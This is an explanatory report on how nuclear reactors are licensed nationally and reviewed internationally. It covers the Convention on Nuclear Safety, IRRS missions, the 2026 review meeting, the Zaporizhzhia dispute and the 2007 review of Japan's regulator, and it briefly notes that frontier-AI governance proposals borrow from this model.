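# National licensing of nuclear reactors under international peer review, and whether the model would be enough for frontier AI

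## How reactors are licensed and what international checks exist

A reactor licence is legal permission from a national authority, called the regulator, to site, build, operate or decommission a nuclear reactor. Every state with nuclear power plants issues its own licences under its own law, and no international organisation can grant, refuse or withdraw one. Other governments and international bodies can only review a state's reports on its own safety arrangements, or send experts when the state invites them, and give advice that the state does not have to follow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in the United Nations system founded in 1957, organises most of this work.

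The two most important international checks are the Convention on Nuclear Safety (the Convention) and the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). The Convention, which dates from 1994, commits its members to general safety duties and to regular meetings at which they review each other's reports. The IRRS is an IAEA programme that sends foreign regulators to examine a state's own regulator at that state's request. Under this arrangement, called peer-reviewed national licensing, states alone decide on licences, while other states review and advise. Some proposals for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, borrow from it.

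### The stages of a licence

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) defines a licence as any authorisation that makes the applicant responsible for siting, designing, constructing, commissioning, operating or decommissioning a plant. Some states cover all of this with one licence and others issue several over the plant's life. The agency's draft revised guidance, *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2024), leaves that choice to each national framework.

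The operator, the company or agency that will hold the licence, first proposes a site and studies its hazards, such as earthquakes and floods, and how many people live nearby. The regulator decides whether the site is safe enough, and in many countries ministers or planning authorities must also agree. Under the Convention, a state must consult neighbouring members that the plant is likely to affect and, on request, give them enough information to make their own assessment, but they cannot veto the plant.

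Before construction starts, the operator submits a safety analysis for the regulator to review. The Convention calls for several independent layers of protection against a release of radioactive material (defence in depth) and for technology that experience or testing has shown to work. During commissioning, the operator tests the finished plant, loads fuel and raises power in steps. The regulator authorises operation only once the tests and the safety analysis show that the plant, as built, matches its design. During operation, the operator must keep the plant within set limits and report significant incidents. The regulator inspects the plant and can change, suspend or revoke the licence.

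A plant may run for decades while knowledge and standards change, so most regulators also require a periodic safety review, commonly every ten years. The operator reassesses the whole plant, and the regulator evaluates the result and decides which improvements to require. The IAEA guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* also gives outside experts a role, but the national regulator still makes the decision.

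In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses commercial reactors. Before the changes to the agency that began in 2025, an applicant could seek a construction permit and, years later, a separate operating licence. From 1989 it could instead apply for a combined licence covering both. An operating licence ran for up to 40 years, and the NRC could renew it for 20 years at a time. The NRC relied on continuous inspection and checks at renewal instead of adopting the ten-yearly review. It did not license every power reactor. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), an explanation of the treaty for the Senate, included an experimental reactor that answered to the Department of Energy among the plants under the Convention. The treaty permits this because its definition of a regulator allows for several bodies in one country.

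### Safety and safeguards

The IAEA also runs safeguards, which are checks that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. Outsiders often confuse safeguards with safety work, but safeguards inspectors do not assess whether a reactor is safe. Unlike the agency's safety work, safeguards involve inspectors with legal rights, which come from agreements between each state and the agency. Most states without nuclear weapons have had to conclude such an agreement because they joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The inspectors visit facilities, compare the state's records with what they find, read monitoring equipment that the agency has installed and confirm inventories of fresh and spent fuel.

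No treaty gives anyone comparable rights over reactor safety worldwide. The agency publishes safety standards in three tiers: Fundamentals (principles), Requirements (conditions a state should meet) and Guides (advice on how to meet them). The standards bind a state only if it adopts or agrees to them, for instance in return for the agency's help with a project.

*The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, a 1997 law-review study by Washington, traces the safety powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency to a 1960 document that let it send safety inspectors to facilities in certain circumstances. The agency never carried out an uninvited safety inspection. In 1976 it rewrote the document and replaced "inspections" with "safety missions", which it has carried out by invitation.

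Washington offers several reasons for the difference. Governments accepted early on that the spread of weapons was an international concern, but they regarded reactor accidents as a domestic matter. The agency worried that it would be morally, if not legally, liable if it helped with safety at a plant that later had an accident. It also had little leverage over a project once it had delivered its assistance. And its statute charges it with spreading the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which is in tension with imposing costly safety measures on countries adopting it.

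### From Chernobyl to an incentive treaty

In 1946 an American policy paper, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, called for an international authority that would own and manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States presented a version to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. For the next four decades, nuclear safety remained almost entirely a national responsibility.

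On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. According to *The “Incentive” Concept as Developed in the Nuclear Safety Conventions* (de Wright, 2007), the accident ended the view that nuclear risks were mainly national. Governments first addressed how to respond to accidents, adopting one treaty on early notification and another on emergency assistance within five months of the disaster (Flakus and Johnson, 1998, *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*). A few years earlier, states had been willing to accept only non-binding guidelines on the same subjects. But the two treaties apply once an accident has happened or is about to, and neither required states to run their reactors more safely.

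A treaty on preventing accidents took eight more years. The declaration of a 1991 IAEA conference called for an international approach to nuclear safety, but held that safety "should be primarily enforced at national levels". *International convention on nuclear safety*, a 1994 paper by IAEA staff members Jankowitsch and Flakus, gives the drafting history. A group of legal and technical experts, at times more than 120 from some 50 countries, met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994. By its second meeting the group had agreed that the treaty should have an "incentive character". Representatives of 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety without a vote on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996.

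"Incentive" here means that the treaty sets broad duties, draws in as many states as possible and relies on reporting and mutual criticism, rather than financial rewards, to raise standards over time. In the negotiations, countries with few or no nuclear plants, most of them European, argued for detailed rules covering the whole civil fuel cycle, and some of them also wanted mandatory controls by the IAEA. Countries with large nuclear programmes wanted a short text of general principles, limited to power plants, and they largely prevailed.

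The case against binding international standards rested partly on sovereignty and partly on practical arguments. Reactor designs differed so much that one technical rulebook would have fitted some of them badly, and older plants often could not meet newer standards at a reasonable cost. Regulators disagreed on method, and it was hard to prove one approach safer than another. Countries had different priorities too. Armenia, short of energy, reopened a Soviet-designed plant at Medzamor that it had closed on safety grounds in 1989 after an earthquake. Critics also predicted that states would agree only on the weakest standards acceptable to all of them, which might undercut stricter national rules.

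This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because an international minimum does not stop any state from asking for more, as long as the treaty makes clear that it is a minimum. The real danger is political, since an operator could cite the international figure to resist a regulator that wanted a tougher one. The point about older plants was harder to answer. The reactors that worried Western governments most were early Soviet designs in central and eastern Europe, and their owners would have had a reason to stay out of a treaty whose standards those plants could not meet. The U.S. Department of State defended the incentive approach for this reason, arguing that countries could join early, apply the principles and build up their safety institutions afterwards.

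The negotiators still had to decide how to tell whether members kept their word. They settled on the argument, which Washington quotes from the drafting group's secretary, that the "enlightened self-interest" of states would prove stronger than any outside control. Governments would want their peers' approval and would improve to get it. There was little evidence for this in 1994. The IAEA had run voluntary reviews of individual plants since the early 1980s, and requests rose sharply after Chernobyl, with 13 missions between 1983 and 1986 and ten in 1987 alone. This demand suggests that many states valued foreign advice, but it is little evidence of how a state that didn't want advice would behave. Washington also reports a suspicion that hosts ignored many of the recommendations because they mainly wanted a favorable review.

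### What the main articles require

The Convention covers land-based civil nuclear power plants, along with waste and fuel storage on the same site. It does not cover military, floating or research reactors. According to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and other catastrophic threats, India declared when it signed that the treaty should apply to military plants too. The treaty's duties fall on its member states, called Contracting Parties, even where private companies own the reactors.

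Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges each Contracting Party to maintain a legal framework that includes national safety requirements, a licensing system that bans operation without a licence, inspection, and enforcement, including the power to suspend or revoke a licence. The article does not set the content of the safety requirements, so two states could both comply with very different rules on, say, how large a flood a coastal plant must withstand. Parties need not adopt the IAEA's standards, though the lawyer Paul Szasz, whom Washington cites, expected a state that did not adopt them to explain to its peers how its own rules protect people equally well.

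Article 8 requires the state to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The separation is needed because an office that has to make nuclear power succeed will find it hard to shut a plant down. The IAEA's standards go further and call for effective independence, meaning that the regulator can reach its decisions without pressure from those who promote or run nuclear power. The word "effective" matters in both texts because a regulator can be a separate body on paper and still follow an energy ministry's wishes, but neither text sets a test for settling disputed cases.

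Article 9 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety gives the licence holder prime responsibility for a plant's safety and requires the state to ensure that the holder meets it. The operator therefore remains responsible for the plant's safety even after the regulator has approved its design.

Reporting and review make up the rest of the machinery. Under Article 5 each Party writes a national report, its own account of how it meets every obligation, before each review meeting. If it falls short somewhere, the report should describe what it is doing or plans to do about that. Articles 20 to 25 govern the meetings:

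- The Parties meet at least every three years to review the reports, and each must have a reasonable opportunity to discuss the others' reports and ask for clarification.
- Every Party has to attend, a duty that some have not met.
- The Parties set their own rules of procedure by consensus. Those rules sort them into country groups, each of which discusses its members' reports; early plans put the five countries with the most reactors in separate groups.
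- A majority can call an extraordinary meeting, for example when a state worries about a reactor across its border.
- After each meeting the Parties publish a summary report, which they also adopt by consensus.

Because the Parties must adopt the summary by consensus, any one of them can block a sentence that singles it out. Article 27 also makes the content of the debates confidential. Negotiators hoped that confidentiality would encourage frank questions, and perhaps it does, but it also keeps the public, which might have added pressure, from following the criticism.

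Under Article 29 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, Parties that disagree about what the Convention means, or whether one of them is applying it, consult each other at a meeting of the Parties. The Convention provides for no court, arbitration or sanctions, and the Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American think tank, concluded that it has no means to compel states to meet the standards they are legally bound to uphold. Its toughest clause covers plants that were already running when the Convention took effect for a state. If the state cannot bring such a plant up to an acceptable level of safety, it should plan to close it "as soon as practically possible", but the timing may take account of energy needs and economic effects. Drafters softened the wording after some governments said they could not afford closures without compensation.

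### An IRRS mission, step by step

Review meetings under the Convention on Nuclear Safety rely on reports that states write about themselves, while missions from the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) visit the country. These missions review the regulator and the laws behind it, so they do not certify any reactor as safe. The IAEA formed the IRRS in 2006 by merging several older review services, and by its own count the IRRS had completed 149 missions by the end of 2024.

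An IAEA peer review mission begins when a government formally requests one, usually two to three years ahead. The IAEA may recommend that a state ask for a mission, but it cannot send a team uninvited. European Union law obliges member states to invite such reviews, while states elsewhere decide whether and when to host one. World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019) describes a typical arrangement, in which a government ministry made the request and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British nuclear regulator, hosted the mission.

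The review has ten core modules, which cover the government's responsibilities, the regulator's organisation, its main processes (authorisation, assessment, inspection, enforcement and the writing of regulations) and emergency preparedness. Two more modules, on the link with security and on countries new to nuclear power, are optional. The host can ask to leave out particular agencies, facilities or activities, but it has to justify the omission. The mission still goes ahead but counts as limited in scope. The host also takes the lead in choosing "policy issues", which are broader questions that it discusses with the review team.

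**Self-assessment.** The host next reviews itself against the IAEA standards, using the agency's questionnaires and software. It answers the questions, attaches evidence, identifies its own weaknesses and drafts an action plan. This usually takes more than nine months. Much of what the visiting team knows on arrival comes from this file, so the review is much better if the host is candid.

Six to nine months before the mission, the team leader and an IAEA coordinator hold a preparatory meeting with the host to settle the terms of reference. The team usually has 12 to 21 members, including IAEA staff and serving regulators from other countries, and is led by a senior foreign regulator. The IAEA recruits the members in consultation with the host to avoid conflicts of interest. The host delivers its self-assessment and supporting documents in English two months before the visit.

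The main mission lasts 9 to 15 days. Reviewers read documents, interview staff and officials, watch the regulator at work and join visits to regulated sites. They can check the self-assessment against what they see and hear, but they have no power to demand documents or summon witnesses, and two weeks is a short time to examine a national system. The 2019 mission to Britain covered 15 regulatory bodies in 11 days.

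The review team's report sorts its findings into recommendations, suggestions and good practices. A recommendation marks a point on which the host does not fully meet an IAEA Safety Requirement. A suggestion draws on the Safety Guides and would make the system more effective, but the host can meet the Requirements without it. For example, a regulator without the legal power to stop an unsafe plant should receive a recommendation, while one that has the power but gives its inspectors an outdated handbook might receive only a suggestion. Neither binds the host, and there is no pass mark. The 2013 edition of the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines*, replaced by a new edition in 2018, states that there is "no absolute measure" of whether a regulatory system is adequate. The host comments on the draft and corrects factual errors, but the findings do not usually change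 at this stage. The agency aims to finish the report within two months of receiving the host's comments.

The IAEA encourages countries that host a review mission to invite a follow-up mission two to four years later to check progress. The follow-up happens only if the host requests it, so a state that has done little can avoid one. In the follow-up missions of 2018 to 2022, the IAEA found that hosts had closed just under 85% of 669 recommendations and suggestions, with individual countries ranging from 50% to 98%. That rate is respectable, but it covers only states that chose to be checked. Many of the items still open concerned nuclear legislation, the regulator's funding and staffing, and national safety policy, which a regulator cannot settle without its government or parliament. Peer review seems to work best on problems the regulator can fix by itself.

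The peer review report goes to the host government, and the IAEA only encourages its release. Britain said it would publish its 2019 report, subject to ministerial agreement. Many states publish their reports, as Japan did after its 2007 mission, four years before the Fukushima accident. But a government can withhold a report it dislikes, leaving the reviewers and the IAEA as the only outsiders who know its contents.

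### Reviews of individual plants

Two further kinds of peer review cover power plants and their operators. At a state's request, the IAEA sends an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) of experts to study how staff run a particular plant. Even if the team advises that it would be imprudent to keep a reactor running, the state decides whether to do so. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, organises reviews in which experienced staff from other operators examine a member's plant and report to that member in confidence.

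## The Convention's review meetings and the 2026 record

A review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, unlike an IRRS mission, needs no invitation. Every Contracting Party has a legal duty to report and to answer its peers, whether or not it has reactors. The Tenth Review Meeting was in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), which the parties adopted by consensus on the last day, the Convention had 98 parties (97 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community), and 87 attended. Thirty-seven had nuclear power plants. Of those, 30 ran reactors, three (Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye) were building their first, and four had only closed ones.

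### From national report to summary report

The cycle began on 5 September 2024, when the parties elected officers and drew lots to form seven country groups. Under the current guidelines (Chinese edition: IAEA, *《核安全公约》审议过程细则*, 2025), the draw spreads countries with large nuclear programmes across the groups. The parties repeat the draw if three of the seven countries with the most reactors are drawn into the same group. Officers may not serve in the group that reviews their own country.

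Each party had to post its national report on a restricted website by 1 September 2025. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) call for a self-assessment that focuses on unsolved problems and action taken since the last meeting. The other parties could send written questions until 15 December, and the reporting state had until 16 March 2026 to reply.

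The parties sent 5,481 questions. They answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR), reports that the authority's staff, mostly from regional offices, read foreign reports and sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries. France received more than 240 questions from its peers. Late reports disrupt this exchange. Uzbekistan, which joined the Convention in July 2025, filed its first report on 2 March 2026, eleven weeks after the deadline for questions. *A Significant Step on the International Stage* (2026), by Uzbekistan's government, says its delegation presented the report on the second day of the meeting, so its peers had little time to study it.

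Before the meeting, a rapporteur in each country group drafts a "country review report" on every member from the questions and the reviewers' comments. The groups then met in parallel over five days. Olivier Dubois, a commissioner of the French authority, chaired one whose 14 members included Ukraine, Canada, Armenia, Ghana and Iceland. That is about three countries a day, so each national system got a few hours at most. The regulator usually leads the delegation, which gives a short presentation, goes through the written questions and takes oral ones. In France's session, an executive of EDF, which runs the country's reactors, also spoke. Other parties may listen, and those that sent written questions beforehand may join the discussion. The group's members then agree on the country review report by consensus.

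In the second week the rapporteurs presented their groups' findings to all the parties, and a working group discussed changes to the procedure. Journalists could attend the opening session and the adoption of the summary report, but not the sessions in between.

Reviewers work almost entirely from what each state tells them. The IAEA's *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2008) records that the parties noted they had to rely on the accuracy and completeness of each state's information, and that reviewing individual plants was not their task. A careful reviewer can still catch a gap or contradiction in a national report. But a state that is mistaken about its own plants, or that hides a defect, can easily pass because the reviewers have no power to inspect them.

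### What a challenge or a suggestion obliges a state to do

In 2026 the country groups recorded 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. The last two categories matter most for safety. The IAEA guidelines define a challenge as either a difficult task beyond the state's day-to-day work or a weakness that the state needs to correct. France received two "key issues", which appear to be its challenges. Its regulator has to review several construction licence applications at once and take a position on running existing reactors beyond 60 years. Both are heavy workloads for a regulator, and neither implies that France broke a rule.

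Under the Convention, a suggestion is an action that a state needs to take to implement the treaty better. In an IRRS report, a suggestion is the milder type of finding. A suggestion under the Convention can be a more serious criticism because it concerns a treaty duty.

Neither finding obliges the state to act on the problem. The state should describe in its next national report what it has done, and the country group at the next meeting records the progress. A state that reported no progress would face questions but no penalty, and its only deadline would be the next meeting, three years away. The state under review also proposes many of the challenges in its own report. It belongs to the group that must reach consensus, so it can resist a finding it dislikes, although the guidelines allow the country review report to record disagreement.

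The totals are weak evidence of whether reactors are becoming safer. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2023), the groups recorded 201 challenges and 61 suggestions at the previous meeting. That meeting covered twice the usual period, because the parties had postponed the 2020 meeting during the pandemic and combined two review cycles. The groups also differ in how they judge. The parties complained of this in 2023, then introduced checklists for good practices and areas of good performance, and complained again in 2026. Britain's regulator, ONR (2026), reported that its group had awarded the country five good practices. That is almost a quarter of the total for all parties, and France received one. Britain may deserve the difference, but seven groups applying the definition differently would also be likely to produce such an uneven distribution.

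### Who took part

Thirteen parties filed no national report for 2026, 11 filed late, and 33 sent no written question. Compliance looks poor in these totals, but much better once one separates the parties with power plants from those without, using the names in the IAEA summary report.

| What the party failed to do | With power plants (37) | Without (61) |
|---|---|---|
| File a national report | 0 | 13 |
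| File its report on time | 1 (China) | 10 |
| Attend the meeting | 0 | 11 |
| Present its report, though it attended | 0 | 8 |
| Send any written question | 2 (Kazakhstan, Mexico) | 31 |
| Answer the questions it received | 1 (Bangladesh) | 2 |

All 37 parties with a nuclear power plant filed a report, came to Vienna and gave a presentation. Only four of them missed any of the steps in the table, compared with 33 of the 61 other parties. One of those steps is sending questions, which the guidelines expect but do not strictly require.

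Some of the four exceptions matter more than others. Kazakhstan's only power reactor closed in 1999, so its silence did little harm. Mexico runs reactors and could have been expected to take an interest in other operators' experience. China has one of the largest fleets, and its late filing gave its peers less time to study it. Bangladesh is the most troubling case because it is building its first plant, and a new regulator has more to gain from foreign questions than an established one.

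One state with an operating plant, Iran, has never joined the Convention. An IRRS mission recommended in 2010 that it join, and it has since started up its reactor at Bushehr. Russia built that plant, and Russian officials said at the time that they might make further help conditional on Iran's membership.

Since 2008, attendance has held steady at about 90% of parties, but the share that filed no report has risen from about 7% to 13% in 2026. In 2008, 55 of 61 parties attended and four filed no report. In 2023, 81 of 91 attended and eight filed no report. Newer members account for the rise, since ten of the 13 non-reporters of 2026 had joined after the 2008 meeting. But only one of the 13, Liberia, had joined since the 2023 meeting, and five others (Angola, Benin, Bolivia, Congo and Libya) had also filed no report for that meeting. The only consequence for those five was that they were named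 on a public list again.

The burden of writing the report does not seem to be the whole explanation. Under the 2025 guidelines, a state with no plants and no declared plans for any can choose to report on only one paragraph of the Convention, Article 16(3), which concerns emergency plans for an accident in a neighbouring country. The parties wrote in 2026 that a "relatively high number" of them had only partly met their obligations, and noted that the presidents of the two previous review meetings had raised the same problem. In response, they encouraged fuller participation and asked the IAEA for more training.

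Whether a country without nuclear plants, such as Benin, files a report makes little direct difference to reactor safety. The absence of such countries as reviewers matters more, because they often have a strong interest in a neighbour's reactor and no industry of their own to protect, which makes them useful critics. About half of them sent no questions in 2026, while 35 of the 37 parties with plants sent at least one. Much of the questioning therefore came from states with plants, which have expertise but may be lenient because they would face the same questions themselves.

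### What the parties think of the process

The most systematic evidence of the parties' own opinion is still a survey in *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO staff sent a web questionnaire to 64 parties, and 32 completed it. They also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, eight of which had not completed the questionnaire, so they heard from 40 in all. To encourage frankness, they promised not to reveal who gave which answers.

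Nearly all the respondents found the Convention very or somewhat useful, both at home and worldwide. They most often credited the duty to set up a strong, independent regulator and the duty to write a national report. Almost all said that presenting reports in country groups was a good way to share safety practices, and three-quarters thought the reports had improved over ten years. Interviewees gave examples of practical effects:

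- Chinese and Pakistani representatives said the Convention had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent.
- American officials agreed, after questions from other parties, to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and licence holders.
- Russian officials said that contacts from review meetings had led to work with Finland on a system for communication between plant operators.

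This is fairly good evidence that the process is useful to participants. Half the parties did not reply, but GAO found them similar to the respondents on points such as region, number of plants and length of membership. The respondents also ran 404 of the world's 437 reactors. A bigger weakness is that the survey asked members whether their own system worked. Governments and regulators that spend months on national reports have reason to think the effort worthwhile, and a favourable opinion is not a measure of safety.

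The Convention provides no such measure. Half the respondents said that the lack of performance metrics limited its usefulness. GAO noted that WANO, the operators' association, already published indicators that governments could adapt, such as the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns. GAO recommended that the U.S. State Department encourage other parties to use metrics in their reports, and the department generally agreed. Sixteen years later, the 2026 summary report still gives the numbers of questions, answers and findings, but no indicator of how safely any party's reactors ran.

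GAO also did not find that the Convention had closed dangerous plants. In 2010 Russia still ran 11 reactors of the Chernobyl type. The European Union had made closing such reactors a condition of membership, and Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia shut eight early Soviet-designed reactors to join. American and EU officials told GAO that nobody had meant the Convention to shut reactors down. That is true of its design, but it also means that the governments most worried about old Soviet plants got them closed by other means, by offering EU membership, which the owners wanted more than the electricity.

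Respondents also commonly complained about money. Almost half said a lack of resources had limited their work on the national report, and half said it had limited their attendance. More than three-quarters could not send people to every country group, since the groups meet at the same time. Video links would have helped, and a technical study by the IAEA found them feasible but identified a risk to confidentiality. In 2023 the parties decided to keep the sessions closed and in person.

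### What the public can read

The parties have long valued confidentiality. About two-thirds of respondents to GAO's survey said the public probably or definitely should not observe review meetings, and several interviewees argued that closed sessions had made national reports fuller. But most respondents wanted the public to see more of the results.

The parties were slow to publish their own papers. For the 2005 meeting, 30 of 55 put their national reports on the IAEA's public website. For 2008, the number fell to 26 or 28 of 60 (GAO gives both figures), and eight countries that had published in 2005, including Japan, did not do so again. Only five parties posted their answers to other states' questions in 2008.

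National reports have since become much easier to find. For the 2014 meeting 36 countries and Euratom published theirs, and for the 2017 meeting every party did, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017). The IAEA now posts each report within 90 days after the meeting unless the state objects. The delay still matters, because only 12 reports were on the agency's website during the 2026 meeting. Some other parties had published theirs at home, but a citizen who wanted to compare countries during the review would have had to search for them one by one.

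The documents that contain the criticism remain closed. Country review reports stay on the restricted website, and so do the written questions and answers unless a state releases its own. The guidelines also bar the summary report from naming any party in connection with a finding. In 2008 the parties agreed that, in some countries, the separation the treaty requires between the regulator and the promoters of nuclear power "may not be fully effective", but the public could not tell which countries they meant.

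Outsiders therefore depend on what each regulator chooses to announce. The French authority listed its two key issues alongside the praise it received. Britain's regulator announced that the country had met all the requirements and described its good practices and areas of good performance, but mentioned no challenges. A reader cannot tell whether the group found none or the regulator left them out.

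### Zaporizhzhia

The public can follow one finding from one meeting to the next because Ukraine, the state concerned, wanted everyone to know about it. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, since 4 March 2022. Ukraine's regulator can no longer enter the site and has ordered all the reactors to stay in cold shutdown, meaning that the chain reaction has stopped and the coolant is below boiling point.

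At the 2023 meeting, Ukraine named as a challenge that Russia's invasion compromised its ability to meet its obligations. Parties in every country group discussed the matter, according to the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), which the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) published for 41 parties. The public summary report of 2023 gives much less detail. One sentence mentions an unnamed party that could only partly fulfil its commitments because of armed conflict. A section on the "extraordinary circumstances in Ukraine" describes how other countries had strengthened their emergency plans and sent aid. The report mentions neither the Zaporizhzhia plant nor Russia's part in the war. The 41 parties regretted in their statement that it did not accurately reflect the discussion.

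Ukraine had wanted more from the meeting's reports. According to Chornobyl NPP's *Joint Review Meeting to the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), its proposals concerned Russia's membership of the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the adopted summary does not mention the subject. Russia, as a party to the Convention, could have blocked any such text. In *Nuclear Safety Convention Review Meeting 2023 was successfully concluded* (2023), however, the Czech regulator SÚJB, whose head presided over the meeting, described the compromise's unanimous adoption in such conditions as a great success.

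The rules required Ukraine to report on its challenge at the next meeting, which it did in April 2026. Before the meeting, it sent 276 questions to other countries, about 5% of all those asked. The problem remained, and nothing Ukraine could do would have removed it. Ukraine told the parties that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of one of its installations.

This time Russia had also included the plant in its own national report, claiming that it had passed to Russian jurisdiction. Euratom and 26 EU countries condemned the claim in a joint written statement, and Canada, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and seven other states aligned themselves with it. They listed ten articles of the Convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling, including those on inspecting the plant, keeping the regulator effective and independent, and ensuring that the licence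 holder meets its responsibility for safety. They also warned against any attempt to restart the reactors, because the site lacked enough cooling water, reliable outside power and regular maintenance.

The UK government argued in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that under Article 4 only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and it asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting. Article 4 does not mention reports, but it requires each party to carry out its obligations "within the framework of its national law". The argument seems to be that only a state whose law lawfully governs a plant can do that. The conclusion is sound if Ukraine has lawful jurisdiction, as the IAEA accepts, but the Convention gave the meeting no means of ruling on the point.

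The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994) defines a nuclear installation as a plant under a party's "jurisdiction" and provides only for consultation when two parties claim the same plant. The parties adopt the summary report by consensus, so Russia could block any sentence that rejected its report, and Ukraine could block any that accepted it. The French authority described the final discussions as lively, with opposing positions on Ukraine taking up a large share of them.

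The resulting sentence states that one party "could only partially fulfil its obligations" because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed with "the reporting on ZNPP" (the plant's initials) and refers readers to a separate report by the meeting's president for their statements. The wording is more specific than in 2023 because it acknowledges the loss of control and identifies the plant, but the heading no longer names Ukraine and refers only to "armed conflicts". Euratom and its partners welcomed the mention.

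IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi had urged delegates at the opening to take geopolitical disputes elsewhere and keep the review technical. There is a good case for this, since if the meeting had broken up over Zaporizhzhia, dozens of other countries would have lost their review and the reactors there would have been no safer. But as a result, the public record assigns the finding to Ukraine, which cannot act on it. Russia, which can, appears in the summary mainly as a participant. It also gave one of the three presentations in a special session on strengthening national regulators.

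War is an extreme case, and the negotiators of the early 1990s did not design the Convention for it. Still, the episode shows that every peer review of this type assumes one state has legal authority over the plant, physical access to it and a wish to keep it safe. Other states ask that state questions and leave the remedy to it. If it loses access, its peers can record the fact, but they cannot take over its inspections or give orders to whoever holds the site.

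The outside presence at Zaporizhzhia consists of IAEA staff, who are there separately from the Convention and in practice only with Russian cooperation. The IAEA's member states have also passed a resolution demanding that Russia leave, with 62 in favour, according to *IAEA demands Russia immediately de-occupy Zaporizhzhia NPP*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Russia has kept the plant. On 10 July 2026 Grossi met the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, in Kaliningrad for a thirteenth round of talks on the plant's safety. The head of Russia's nuclear regulator was part of the Russian delegation, according to Atommedia's *Interagency consultations between Russia and the IAEA on Zaporozhskaya NPP* (2026).

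### Which reactors the Convention covers

The definition at the centre of the Zaporizhzhia dispute is also hard to apply to some new reactors. In 1994 the phrase "land-based civil nuclear power plant" described nearly every civil reactor that worried governments. Companies are now developing small, factory-built reactors, some of which would float, move from place to place or supply heat to industry. Floating reactors fall outside the Convention, but it is less clear whether a reactor that supplies heat to a chemical works and generates no electricity is a "power plant", or whether a transportable unit is "land-based" while it is on a lorry.

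If a reactor does not count as a nuclear installation, the Convention does not require the state to license it, to keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy, or to report on it to other parties. National law may well require licensing anyway, but other parties would have no right to ask about the reactor.

The definition also determines when the duties end. A plant stops being an installation once the operator has permanently removed the fuel from the core and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning programme. Lithuania reached that point after its Ignalina plant moved the last container of spent fuel out of the reactor units in April 2022. In 2026 its delegation presented the country for the first time as one with no nuclear installation, according to VATESI's *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on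 Nuclear Safety* (2026). Lithuania still received 53 questions, and its report dealt mainly with emergency plans, including for an accident at the nuclear plant in neighbouring Belarus.

France, Japan and Canada proposed in 2026 that the parties discuss which types of reactor the Convention should cover. The parties agreed that a "thoughtful discussion" was needed, but only asked the meeting's officers to consider adding an item to the agenda of the next organisational meeting on how to address the subject. The existing definition also needed correcting, because the French version of Article 2 did not match the other languages. The IAEA had proposed corrections on 7 April, six days before the meeting opened.

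An agreed interpretation of the Convention would be the quickest way to include new designs, but it would need consensus. A formal amendment is harder. If the parties do not all agree on the text, two-thirds of those voting must agree to send it to a diplomatic conference. An amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties have ratified it, and only for states that ratify it. States tried to amend the Convention after the Fukushima accident and failed. For now, the guidelines allow a state without power plants to report voluntarily on civil reactors of other types. The next review meeting will run from 9 to 20 April 2029, and some of the new reactors may be operating before the parties decide whether the Convention applies to them.

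## The 2007 review of Japan's regulator and the Fukushima accident

Conditions for peer review were much better in Japan than at occupied Zaporizhzhia, where it could do little. Japan, a wealthy democracy with a large nuclear industry, hosted a senior IRRS team in June 2007, cooperated fully with it and later published its report. In March 2011 three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Comparing the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) with the investigations that followed the accident shows which weaknesses the foreign regulators noticed, which they overlooked and what Japan did about their advice.

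### A regulator inside a ministry

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's commercial reactors from 2001 until a new authority replaced it in 2012. According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, the trade ministry had been responsible for developing nuclear power since the 1950s, and from 1978 its minister also licensed commercial reactors. In 1999 an uncontrolled chain reaction at a fuel factory in Tokaimura killed two workers. Another government body, the Science and Technology Agency, had failed to assess the factory's hazards properly or inspect it effectively.

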